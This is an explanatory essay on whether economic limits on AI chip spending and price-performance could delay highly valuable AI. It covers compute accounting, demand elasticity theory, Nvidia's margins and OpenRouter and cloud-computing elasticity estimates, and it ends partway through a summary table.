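# Economic limits on AI chips and the timing of highly valuable AI

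## How chip spending becomes computing power, and why forecasters care

AI companies have been rapidly adding the specialised chips that their systems run on. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later, roughly a fourfold increase each year. This growth comes from companies spending more on chips and from each dollar buying more computation. Some forecasters expect both trends to weaken within years, so they expect the most economically important AI systems to arrive later than a simple projection of past growth would suggest.

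### What AI chips do

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. None of the 10,000 results depends on the others, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on many of them at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) already had this design because, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, drawing shapes on a screen also relies on multiplying tables of numbers. An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

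In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second (FLOP/s).

Developers need compute for training and inference. In the main stage of training a language model, the model predicts the next word in a passage of text, and the computer compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve it. This repeats across a vast body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that looks back at an early forecast. A machine doing 10¹⁵ FLOP every second would need about three years for that, and a thousand such machines would need a little over a day if they lost no time coordinating.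 Inference means running the trained model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model needs another pass through them to produce each new token (a word or part of a word). A developer pays for a training run once, but the inference bill grows with the number of users and the amount of output.

Developers pay for more training compute because it has fairly consistently produced better models. Epoch AI noted in 2022 that many successful methods dated from decades earlier and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. More inference compute lets a company serve more customers and lets each model work longer on a task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year and demand for them about tenfold, though the two are hard to compare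 directly. Leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the companies for which a breakdown exists.

### The accounting

What a buyer gets for the money depends on price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of chip spending buys. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times as much as the company's P100 of 2016, yet Epoch AI calculates that it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The amount of compute that a year's spending buys is then a simple product:

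compute purchased = spending on chips × price-performance

Growth rates multiply in the same way. If spending doubles in a year and price-performance rises 1.5 times, compute triples. If spending stops growing, compute grows only 1.5 times.

Growth in newly installed AI computing power equals, by definition, growth in chip spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. The difficulty is finding the right numbers. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew about 70% in 2025, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together imply that newly installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI estimates that it grew by a factor of 2.7, so the inputs must be off. Capital spending is probably a poor proxy for chip purchases, partly because it includes buildings, and the 30% is a long-run average that may not match any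 single year.

The identity also describes purchases, and chips last for years, so the stock of working chips can keep rising after purchases level off. A single company can grow faster than the whole industry by taking a larger share of it. In an Epoch AI example, the two leading developers hold 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as world supply. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

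Spending and price-performance may also influence each other. Economists describe the link with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If elasticity is above 1 (elastic demand), cheaper compute raises total spending, which is one form of the Jevons effect. If it is below 1 (inelastic demand), total spending falls, and at exactly 1 it stays the same.

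In a demand shift, by contrast, buyers want more compute at every price, for example because a new model turns out to be good at programming. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes falling compute costs and rising total spending as a "Classic Jevons Paradox", but a demand shift that coincided with falling costs would produce the same pattern. The difference matters for forecasts because spending that rises as compute gets cheaper will slow when price-performance improvements slow, while spending that rises as AI gets more useful may not.

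Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a dense chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the term loosely for any steady improvement in computers. Extra transistors give designers more to build with but don't guarantee higher speed or a lower price, and AI chips have also improved through design changes that the transistor count leaves out. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning software and training improvements that reach the same capability with less calculation. Astral Codex Ten cites recent growth figures of 3.6 times a year for the physical compute in the largest training runs and 3.0 times a year for algorithms, which multiply to nearly elevenfold annual growth in effective compute.

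### The argument for a delay

In its plainest form the argument has three premises:

1. Buyers will not keep raising their spending on chips at the recent pace.
2. Gains in price-performance rest on a few engineering techniques that are running out.
3. Progress in AI needs the growing compute.

It concludes that highly valuable AI will come later than the trends suggest.

The argument for a limit on AI spending rests mostly on how large the spending already is. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and notes that it now consumes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Spending that large can't double every year for long unless the economy around it changes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the loans behind one developer's expansion and finds that lenders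 are willing enough that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That evidence covers the next few years, so spending could still reach a limit later.

Epoch AI credits recent hardware gains to better chip architectures, denser transistors and lower-precision arithmetic, in which chips store each number in fewer bits and so process more numbers per second. The common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further reductions. But price-performance can also improve because chips get cheaper. One projection in *Transformative AI and Compute* is a 144-fold gain over about twenty years, with a factor of 18 from faster chips and a factor of 8 from cheaper ones. The savings come partly from a slowdown itself, because manufacturers that change designs less often can spread development costs over more chips and longer production runs. Running out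 of these techniques would therefore slow the gains but not end them immediately.

The premise about compute may not hold, because slower growth in physical compute means slower growth in effective compute only if algorithmic progress does not speed up to compensate. Algorithmic progress could also slow down, since researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new algorithms.

Even if all three premises are true, the length of the delay depends on how much more compute the goal requires. Suppose some level of AI needs 1,000 times today's compute. If compute triples every year, the industry gets there in a little over six years. If compute grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, it takes seventeen. For a goal that needs only ten times today's compute, the same slowdown moves the date from about two years away to a little under six. A forecaster who thinks the goal is close can therefore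 accept all three premises and move the date by only a few years.

### Where the argument came from

Warnings that this growth cannot last predate the current boom. *Transformative AI and Compute* recounts a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey, who assumed that no project would spend more than 1% of US GDP and estimated that the growth in spending would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years. More than 3.5 years have passed, and spending is still rising. In 2020, Neil Thompson and colleagues judged the growth in computing for deep learning to be economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

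The question became central to forecasting through a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated the same year. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model. She estimated how much compute that would take by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected what a developer could afford by multiplying three quantities: how much calculation a dollar buys, how many dollars someone will spend on one training run, and how much algorithms have improved. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra projected that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

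Ajeya Cotra's model included economic limits from the start, since each factor in it levels off. The argument for a delay therefore has more force against forecasters who extend recent growth in a straight line. It is less clear whether Cotra set the right limits. Cotra described the estimates as still very much in flux when announcing the draft, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra had spent relatively little time on the affordability half. Astral Codex Ten finds that the projections for spending and hardware prices were close to what happened, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra assumed. A forecast of delay based on chips alone could also underestimate progress in software.

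In 2023, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, criticised Cotra's model and its successors for their hasty treatment of some of their most important inputs. The author, who had entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments about AI, accepted that extrapolating broad trends is usually safer over long periods, but wanted forecasters to start from what the semiconductor industry knows about its own costs and bottlenecks. That industry has grown faster than the world economy for decades, and has used its own improved hardware along the way, but has never had runaway growth.

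The essay describes two ways AI could fail to transform the economy in the coming decades. In the first, companies cannot earn back what they spend on developing AI, perhaps because free or second-rank models stay close behind the leading ones, so they stop increasing their spending. This supports the spending premise without relying on the sheer size of the spending. In the second, AI advances but does little to speed up the physical and experimental work needed for further progress. The author lists signs to watch for but chose not to estimate the inputs of an economic model, so the essay is more useful for identifying what could cause a delay than for estimating how long one would last.

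### Three meanings of "highly valuable AI"

People who disagree about when highly valuable AI will arrive often have different events in mind. The least demanding is AI that earns large revenue. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, were together earning revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter. By this definition, highly valuable AI already exists, and a shortage of compute can only affect how much larger the business gets.

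A stronger meaning is AI that can do most remote work, the jobs a person could do entirely through a computer. The closest formal version is in a 2023 report by Tom Davidson (abstract published by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy). Davidson's best guess is that AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily automate 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. With a gap that large, the growth rate of compute changes the timing by years. The definition concerns what AI could do, and employers may take much longer to hand the work over.

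Transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, would change the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Today's revenue is far below that scale, since You and Bye put the whole generative AI market at around one-thousandth of the world economy.

How much economic limits matter depends on which of these a forecaster means. The limits come too late to delay large revenue. Transformative AI looks the most exposed to them, since it probably needs the most additional compute and so the longest run of rising budgets. But revenue from the lesser achievements would help pay for it. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys compute, and compute makes better AI. An industry that already did a large part of the world's office work could afford far more chips than one earning $100 billion a year, so a spending ceiling that looks firm today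 might be higher by then.

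## What economic theory says about chip demand and price

Companies may have been raising their chip budgets because compute keeps getting cheaper or because AI keeps getting more useful. Price theory shows how large each effect would have to be to produce recent budget growth, but it can't measure either one.

### How much growth cheaper chips can explain

The simplest demand curve for this purpose has the same elasticity at every price:

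Q = A × P^(−e)

Q is the amount of compute that buyers purchase in a year, P is the price of a unit of compute, and e is the price elasticity of demand. A is everything else that affects how much buyers want, including how good the models are, so a demand shift is a change in A. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026), a paper about Bitcoin mining, gives the general definition of elasticity as −(P/Q) × (dQ/dP), where dQ/dP is the rate at which quantity changes as the price changes. On the demand curve Q = A × P^(−e), that rate is −e × A × P^(−e−1), and multiplying it by −P/Q leaves e.

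If price-performance improves by a factor g each year, the price of a unit falls from P to P/g after one year. If A stays fixed, purchases become A × (P/g)^(−e), which is g^e times the old amount. Spending is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of g^e / g = g^(e−1), and it rises only if e is above 1. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks stated the same condition for any input to production, that a larger supply of the input raises its owners' total income if the elasticity of demand for it exceeds one.

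Suppose g is 1.49. This is one estimate of the hardware trend, and it is faster than the 30% a year that Epoch AI uses. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates that the leading developers' compute grows about threefold a year. The last column below shows how much A would have to grow each year to make up the difference.

| Elasticity (e) | Compute growth from cheaper chips | Spending growth from cheaper chips | Demand shift needed for threefold growth |
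|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 1.04 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 1.49 | 1.35 |

Cheaper chips could explain the whole threefold rise only if the elasticity were nearly 2.8. Explaining half of it (a factor of about 1.7) would require an elasticity of nearly 1.4. Hull and Sattath list published estimates for cloud computing that range from about 0.5 to 1.2. If the elasticity for AI compute is similar, most of the growth must have come from shifts in demand, presumably because the models got better. At Epoch AI's slower hardware trend, cheaper chips explain even less of the growth.

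The same column shows how fast compute would grow if price-performance stopped improving while demand kept shifting at its old pace. Compute would still grow by a factor of 2.46 a year with an elasticity of 0.5, but only by a factor of 1.35 with an elasticity of 2. Demand would probably keep shifting only if the models kept getting better.

Along a fixed demand curve, buyers take more only when the price falls, so if price and quantity rise together, the curve must have shifted. *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of its older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, even as the industry kept adding newer chips. The price of tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. Nvidia has an incentive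 to describe demand as strong, but rising rents on old hardware are hard to explain with cheaper compute.

The weakest part of this arithmetic is the assumption that elasticity is constant. Hull and Sattath also consider a straight-line demand curve, Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), on which the elasticity is 3 at the starting price of 1. By the time the price has fallen by a third, the elasticity has dropped to 1, and any further cut reduces total spending. At 49% a year, chips would reach that point in about twelve months. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, thought demand curves had no practical value except close to the current price. He added that this was even more true of demand for things people buy in order to make something else. AI chips fall into that category.

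### Derived demand

Marshall called the demand for flour mills and ovens "derived" because people want them only to help make bread, which they want for its own sake. Companies likewise buy AI chips for the services the chips help produce, such as answers to questions or working computer code.

St John (2025), in *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand*, says that the elasticity of demand for an input depends on its share of total costs, on how easily producers can substitute other inputs for it, and on the elasticity of demand for the final product. In its standard form the rule is

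e = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

where s is the input's share of costs and η (eta) is the elasticity of demand for the product. The last term, σ (sigma), measures how readily producers switch between this input and the others when relative prices change. The formula assumes that the other inputs stay available at unchanged prices.

Suppose chips make up 60% of costs, which is near the upper end of the share that AI companies spend on chips and computing time, and take illustrative values of 1.5 for η and 0.2 for σ. If chips get 10% cheaper, the cost of AI services falls by 6%, and customers want 9% more of them. Companies also switch slightly from other inputs to chips, which adds 0.8% to chip demand. Demand for chips therefore rises by 9.8%, an elasticity of 0.98. Even though customers respond strongly to the price of AI, the fall in chip prices slightly reduces total spending on chips. The true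 share of chips is lower than 60%, because bills for computing time also cover buildings and electricity. At 40%, the elasticity would be 0.72.

Marshall thought a small cost share always made demand less elastic. He gave the example of striking plasterers, whose wages are such a small part of the cost of a house that a 50% rise would hardly discourage anyone from building one. Under the formula, this rule holds only when η is larger than σ, and St John's model confirms Marshall's other three rules but not this one. AI chips, by contrast, are one of the AI industry's largest costs, so changes in their price reach customers.

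Demand for Nvidia's chips is more elastic than demand for AI chips in general, because a customer who finds Nvidia too expensive can rent Google's TPUs. Observer reports that sales of TPU systems contributed to a 103% rise in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In a general shortage of AI chips, buyers have to fall back on human workers or on software that needs less computation. A column that NDTV carried in August 2026 gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that US export controls cut off from Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek compressed part of what a model stores while running, which reduced the company's need for chip memory by about 96%.

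More efficient software can also increase demand for chips. Suppose a company finds a method that halves the compute needed for each answer, and compute is the only cost, so the price of an answer halves too. If η is 2, customers want four times as many answers and the company needs twice as many chips. If η is 0.5, they want 1.4 times as many answers and the company needs about 30% fewer chips. When η is 2, better software would therefore look like a demand shift in the chip market, even though the models were no more capable.

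### Short-run and long-run elasticity

Most ways of responding to a change in the price of compute take time. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that the cloud company CoreWeave has more than 98% of its compute on contracts of over three years. Those customers' bills don't change when the market price does. Engineers need months or years to rewrite software for a different chip, and a company that thinks of a new product because compute has become cheaper still has to build it and find customers.

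The NDTV columnist expects this sort of delay. Nvidia was raising its server prices by more than 15%, and the columnist predicted that the big technology companies would keep buying but start to take efficiency more seriously. They may have a lot of room to improve. A chip start-up founder told the columnist that AI companies were using less than 15% of their GPUs' theoretical capacity, though the founder has an obvious interest in saying so. Demand that looks inelastic for six months after a price rise could therefore prove quite elastic over five years.

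Purchases of long-lasting equipment can instead respond more at first than in the long run. Suppose a company keeps 100 chips and replaces 20 of them each year. If the price falls and the company decides it wants 110, it buys 30 chips that year, 50% more than before. After that it needs only 22 a year, 10% more than at the start. A study of chip sales in the first year would overstate the lasting response, while a study of rented computing time over a few weeks would probably understate it. Forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead need the long-run elasticity, which is harder to observe than the short-run one.

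### What Nvidia's margin implies

A seller's profit margin offers an indirect way to estimate elasticity. Suppose each chip costs c to make and sells for P. If the seller raises the price by 1%, it earns an extra 1% of P on every chip it still sells, but it loses e% of its sales, each of which would have brought in a profit of P − c. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss cancel out, so P = e × (P − c), or

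(P − c) / P = 1 / e

Under the Lerner condition, named after the economist Abba Lerner, a profit-maximizing firm's markup as a share of price equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its product. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026 and 75.0% for the quarter before. A markup of 75% gives an elasticity of 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33.

This would mean demand for Nvidia's chips is elastic, but the formula would give that result even if demand were inelastic. Margins can't exceed 100%, so the formula always gives an elasticity of at least 1. The estimate also covers only Nvidia's chips. Because Nvidia's customers can use Google's chips or design their own, demand for AI chips as a whole should be less elastic than demand for Nvidia's.

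Gross margin is also a poor stand-in for the markup in the formula, which compares the price with the cost of making one more chip. Gross margin is an average over everything the company sold, using its recorded costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia expects its margin to drop to 71% or 72% in the following quarter because it is absorbing higher component costs while honouring prices it had already agreed. With a margin of 71.5%, the formula gives a higher elasticity of 1.40, even though nothing about the buyers has changed.

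More importantly, Nvidia doesn't seem to set prices the way the formula assumes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that GPUs were in short supply and that the company filled orders roughly in the order they arrived. He said it never sold to the highest bidder and kept to a quoted price even if demand went "through the roof", because he wanted customers to be able to depend on Nvidia. Huang has since left, but Tom's Hardware reports that demand still exceeds supply and that Nvidia plans new prices for its next fiscal year.

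When buyers are queuing, the next customer in line takes the chip, so a small price rise doesn't cause the lost sales that are supposed to balance the gain. A company that holds its price down to protect long-term relationships is charging less than the price that would currently earn the most profit, so the true elasticity is below 1.33 and could be below 1. Scarce production capacity has the opposite effect. If making one more chip for one customer means making one fewer for another, the chip's real cost is higher than its accounting cost, so the true markup is smaller and the implied elasticity is larger. Because there is no way to estimate the size of these opposing errors, 1.33 is a weak basis for a forecast.

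### What a chip could rent for

In a 2026 argument about rental prices, Dwarkesh Patel notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year while the leading developers' compute grew only threefold, so each unit of compute was bringing in more than three times as much money as a year earlier. Patel sees three ways this can happen: developers earn higher margins, they move compute from training to serving customers, or compute gets more expensive. He thinks developers will resist cutting back on training. Higher margins alone could get Anthropic to $1 trillion of revenue by the end of 2027 only if they reached about 95%, which he finds hard to believe. He therefore concludes that compute would have to get more expensive for the revenue trend to continue. Patel doesn't insist that it will continue, and Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 is a reason to doubt it.

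He then considers the extreme case, in which a single H100 could run an AI software engineer as good as a human one. At current pay for engineers, the chip should then rent for over $250,000 a year. That is 15 times the spot price (the price of short-term rental) he cites, which is $1.90 an hour, or a little under $17,000 a year. The estimate could be low, since a chip can work all 8,760 hours of the year and a full-time employee works about 2,000.

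The argument holds only if rents follow what a chip can earn instead of what it costs to replace. According to Dylan Patel, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If manufacturers could produce newer chips without limit, each generation would push the H100's rent down, perhaps to $0.70 an hour by 2027. Because they can't, buyers bid for the chips that exist, and the price depends on how much money a model can make on them. Dwarkesh Patel agrees that compute will become cheap again once production catches up, so his $250,000 figure applies to a period of scarcity.

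Engineers are well paid partly because they are scarce, so the premium would shrink as chips did more engineering work. The demand curve from earlier gives an idea of how much extra supply it would take to eliminate the premium. If demand for engineering stays fixed, its price falls by a factor of 15, enough to wipe out the whole premium over today's spot price, once the supply of engineering work has grown by a factor of 15^e, where e is the elasticity of demand. That is about a fourfold increase with an elasticity of 0.5, 15-fold with 1, and 225-fold with 2. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each could do an engineer's job, and the number kept growing several-fold each year, the premium might not last long in the inelastic case but could last for many years in the elastic case.

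Patel replies that demand won't stay fixed. Assuming that it will means assuming that the economy has a fixed amount of work to be done, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. He says economists generally believe that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because a larger skilled workforce can specialise more and invents more. In the notation used here, the newcomers increase A as well as Q. He admits that so much AI labour might arrive so fast that the rule no longer holds.

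Several readers who responded to Patel thought this admission undermined most of the argument. One wrote that workers take years to respecialise, while a company can copy an AI worker at once. Another pointed out that immigrants are consumers and AI workers aren't. The second objection seems weaker, because somebody receives the income that AI workers earn and can spend or invest it. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because immigration usually adds a small fraction to a workforce each year, so employers have time to find uses for the new people. A several-fold increase within two years would run into shortages of everything else a software project needs, starting with people who know what to build and customers ready to change how they work.

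Marshall also held that the most anyone will pay for an input is the price at which the quantity produced sells, minus the cost of all the other inputs. As the number of AI engineers grows, the product gets cheaper and the other inputs get scarcer, and both leave less to pay for the chip. One of Patel's readers made a similar point about drug design, where AI can speed up the search for a compound but someone still has to test it on patients.

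Even if the work keeps its value, that value may not go to the chip's owner. Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin on serving its Fable model is probably above 80%. If a developer kept 80% of the $250,000, the chip would rent for $50,000, about three times the spot price instead of fifteen. While chips are scarce, competition between developers should raise the rent, because rivals with equally good models would bid against one another for chips until most of their margin had gone to the chips' owners. A reader argued that this competition would lower the rent, but competition lowers rents when it is between suppliers who can expand output.

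Patel himself raises another doubt by citing a 1980 bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the following decade, and he lost because high prices led people to find more metal and use less of it. Patel suspects that compute is different, since its supply responds more slowly and it has fewer substitutes. That seems right over two or three years, but it is much less certain over ten, given how much capacity AI companies apparently leave idle.

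If rents rose even threefold, companies could justify much larger chip budgets, but the amount of compute they could buy would not grow in proportion. As long as manufacturers can't expand output, higher bids mostly raise the price of existing chips.

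## Statistical estimates of how AI and cloud demand respond to price

Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". Spending could also have risen for reasons other than lower prices, and the two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give an elasticity. A better estimate would compare sales of the same product, at the same time, at different prices.

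### Identical models at different prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Some are open-source, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, so any company with enough GPUs can sell access to them. By late 2025, 14 open models each had at least ten sellers, called providers. Providers often charge very different prices for the same open model. Prices for closed models barely differ between providers, probably because contracts fix them, so the paper estimates elasticities for open models only.

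Each observation in their data is one provider selling one model on one day. They had 32,539 of these, the earliest from around April 2025, and fitted an equation of this form:

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum text length + fixed effects + error

Because tokens and price are both in logarithms, β is the percentage change in tokens that goes with a 1% rise in price. It is negative when buyers prefer lower prices, and the elasticity is β without the minus sign. A fixed effect is a separate constant for each member of a group, such as each model. It removes the permanent differences between models, so the equation no longer compares good models with bad ones.

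The first estimate included a constant for each date and no other controls. It gave a β of −0.55, which would make demand quite inelastic. This understates how sensitive buyers are to price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users. Adding a constant for each model changed β to −1.08.

A provider might still be both cheap and better in some way that isn't in the data, such as having fewer outages. The third version therefore has a constant for each provider-model pair and another for each model-date pair. It gave −1.11, the paper's preferred estimate.

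Suppose, for example, that providers A and B each sell 100 million tokens of the same model on Monday, at $1 per million. On Tuesday a popular app adopts the model. B still charges $1 and sells 200 million tokens, while A cuts its price to 90 cents and sells 225 million. The constant for that model on Tuesday absorbs the doubling caused by the app, and the constant for each provider would absorb any lasting preference for A or B. After these corrections, A's price has fallen 10% and its sales have risen 12.5% relative to B's, an elasticity of about 1.1.

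### From one provider to the whole market

An elasticity of 1.11 is just above the threshold for a Jevons effect, but Demirer and colleagues interpret it as evidence against one in the short run. They reason that when a provider cuts its price, it wins customers from other providers, which increases its own sales but not total sales.

The size of this correction depends on where the extra tokens come from. Suppose each provider is small and 60% of the tokens it gains after a price cut would otherwise have gone to competitors. Only 40% is new use, so if every provider cut its price together, the elasticity for the whole market would be 0.4 × 1.11, or about 0.44. For the market elasticity to reach 1, at least 90% of the extra tokens would have to be new use, which seems unlikely when competitors sell the same model. But the paper doesn't measure this share, and it can't be calculated from the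 preferred equation, because the constant for each model and date removes any change in the model's total use.

The provider-level figure is uncertain, and the paper describes it as preliminary. Its standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's routing algorithm. Customers can choose a provider themselves or let the algorithm choose, and the algorithm takes price into account, so a provider that cuts its price can gain traffic even if no customer notices the cut.

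The provider-level estimate of 1.11 could also be too low. It is surprisingly low given that providers of the same open model sell almost the same thing. One explanation may be that providers raise prices when their machines are busy, so that high prices coincide with heavy use and hide part of the buyers' response. The paper says it can't fully rule out feedback of this kind, and its data show a weak sign that providers run slower when they have more traffic. If the true provider-level elasticity were 3 and 60% of the gains still came from competitors, the market elasticity would be 1.2. The case against a short-run Jevons effect therefore depends on both the reasoning about competitors and the provider-level estimate being about right.

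OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nearly half of its recent use is for programming, and its customers are disproportionately young start-ups. It handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed in the second quarter alone. The elasticity estimates also exclude closed models, which processed about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens by December.

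Launches of new models also provide some evidence about total demand. Demirer and colleagues tracked use for about 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model that was not among the most capable, seemed to add to total use. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a popular coding app, seemed to do the same. It gained a large share of the market within a week, while use of the other leading models stayed on trend.

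These launches suggest that very low prices can bring in new use quickly, which is some evidence against a very low market elasticity. They aren't enough to estimate that elasticity, because each launch combined a new product with a low price, and some developers may have moved existing work to OpenRouter from elsewhere.

Demirer and colleagues point out that demand could respond much more to price over several years, because firms need time to decide whether and how to use language models. They consider this consistent with the enormous growth in token use across the industry, though better models could also explain that growth.

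The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in 2026. Its abstract lists four findings, down from six in the working paper, and includes neither the earlier elasticities nor new estimates. The 2025 figures therefore remain preliminary.

### Comparing cheap and expensive models

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same marketplace by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. The team couldn't read the requests, but they knew which model handled each one, when, and how many tokens it used. Their price analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025 and takes a different approach, comparing each model's total use with its effective cost. This cost is an average across input and output tokens that accounts for discounts on text the provider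 has already stored.

Across all models, cost and use were only weakly related, although use of some very cheap models soared. Each point in this comparison is a different product, whereas a demand curve describes how much of a single product people buy at different prices. The pattern therefore doesn't show that most buyers care little about price and a few care a great deal.

Suppose translators buy 100 million tokens from a model that costs 20 cents per million, and programmers buy 100 million from a better model that costs $2 per million. Each group might halve its use if its own model doubled in price. But a line fitted to price and use across the two models would be flat, which would suggest that price doesn't matter.

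Demirer and colleagues found that people using models for search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens in late 2025, while people using them for translation paid 17 cents. They also found that open models cost 87% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but were used much less. Buyers presumably see differences that the benchmarks don't measure, or distrust the open models for other reasons.

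The same problem affects the cheap models that became popular. A model may gain users because it is cheap, good enough for a common task, or the default in a popular app. Aubakirova and colleagues stress that their data are observational and depend on which models are available, what they cost and what users prefer. In the other study, adding a constant for each model nearly doubled the estimated elasticity, so a comparison that ignores differences between models could be very inaccurate.

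### What cloud customers do

Cloud companies have rented out computers for much longer than anyone has sold tokens. Hull and Sattath looked for an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for the matrix arithmetic used in AI, found none, and turned to three studies of cloud computing. In the oldest, Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimate the elasticity of demand for Amazon's early cloud service at 1.2 in 2013. Customers were still discovering the cloud then, so it is hard to separate their response to lower prices from the spread of a new technology.

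The newer estimates are lower. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) found average elasticities between 0.629 and 0.942 across groups of virtual machines, which are parts of a physical computer rented out as if they were separate computers. Only one category of large customers had an elasticity slightly above 1. Brand, Castillo and colleagues (2025) estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 where both on-demand and spot rental were available. On-demand customers pay a fixed rate and keep a machine for as long as they like, while spot customers pay less for spare capacity that the cloud company can take back.

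As with the token estimates, part of the measured response comes from customers switching between products. So if demand for individual groups of machines is inelastic, total short-run demand is probably even more inelastic.

Cloud companies don't usually see each other's records, so it is also hard to tell whether a lost customer moved to a competitor or stopped computing. In *Spatial Competition and Missing Data*, Wang, LaRiviere and Kannan (2019) had detailed data on one company's customers but only total sales for a second, so they built a statistical model to fill in the missing information.

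Customers may also be slow to react even when switching would be easy. Jin (2026), in *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare*, studied customers who could switch to another product in the same series, from the same cloud company and in the same data centre. Switching took little engineering work and cost almost nothing in fees, but many customers still did not switch. Jin attributes this mainly to how the customers' organisations work. A low elasticity in such a market partly reflects decisions that customers have not yet made, and it should rise as they make them.

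The delay can last for years. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* follows nearly 100,000 firms that adopted cloud computing. They became 33% more productive at using it during the first year and took four years to reach a stable level. A firm that gets a third more work from each machine pays about 25% less per unit of work, even if the rental price hasn't changed. Estimates based on listed prices leave out this fall in the effective price and any new uses it makes worthwhile.

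The table sets the estimates side by side. The cloud figures are as Hull and Sattath report them.

| Product | Period | Method or setting | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from open models on OpenRouter | April to December 2025 | Compares all models and providers on the same date | 0.55 |
| Same | Same | Adds a constant for each model | 1.08 |
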